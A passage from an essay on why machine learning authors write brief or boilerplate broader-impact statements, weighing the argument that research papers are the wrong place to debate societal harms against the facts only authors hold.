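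The four explanations can all be true of the same author. She may think her paper is harmless because she never learned to look for harms, and she may never learn because nobody rewards her for it. A conference that wants better replies would need to give authors good examples and have someone read what they write. Examples alone would mostly help authors write more convincing boilerplate, while stricter reviewing alone would punish people for failing at something nobody had taught them.

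### Whether a paper is the right place

Some authors could accept this account and still defend a short reply by arguing that a research paper is the wrong place for the debate. Reviewers can check a proof or repeat an experiment, but they have no comparable way to check a forecast about society, and the authors are usually not experts on society. The debate would be better informed if people who study such questions held it somewhere with more room than a paragraph at the end of a paper on optimisation.

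This defence draws on the "value-free ideal", which has been influential since the 1960s and limits how far scientists should bring social, ethical or political values into their work. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite Heather Douglas's account of it. Scientists who follow the ideal can still care about harm. For example, a physicist can campaign against nuclear weapons as long as she leaves the campaign out of her papers.

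*Pacing the Frontier* is a good argument for raising safety objections outside individual papers. Its signatories were worried about a race between companies and countries, which no single author can slow. A joint statement to a government addresses that problem directly, while readers would soon ignore the same warning at the end of 12,000 conference papers. Papers can also come out too late to influence what companies do. One researcher told Deng and colleagues that by the time a paper describing the limitations of some AI models came out, the product team had already built those models into new features, and that such teams generally don't read the papers.

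The defence works less well for facts that only the authors have. An outside expert can write about deepfakes in general, but only the people who built a generator know which safeguards they tried, what they left out of the training data and which alarming result they saw once and didn't pursue. If the paper omits these facts, other people will have to debate the risks without knowing them.

The defence also depends on the debate happening somewhere else. Senior researchers can publish essays and sign statements that journalists report, but most authors have no such audience. Many of the company researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed said their organisations had procedures for discussing a project's benefits but none for discussing its harms. One described conversations about harm at work as "side chatter".
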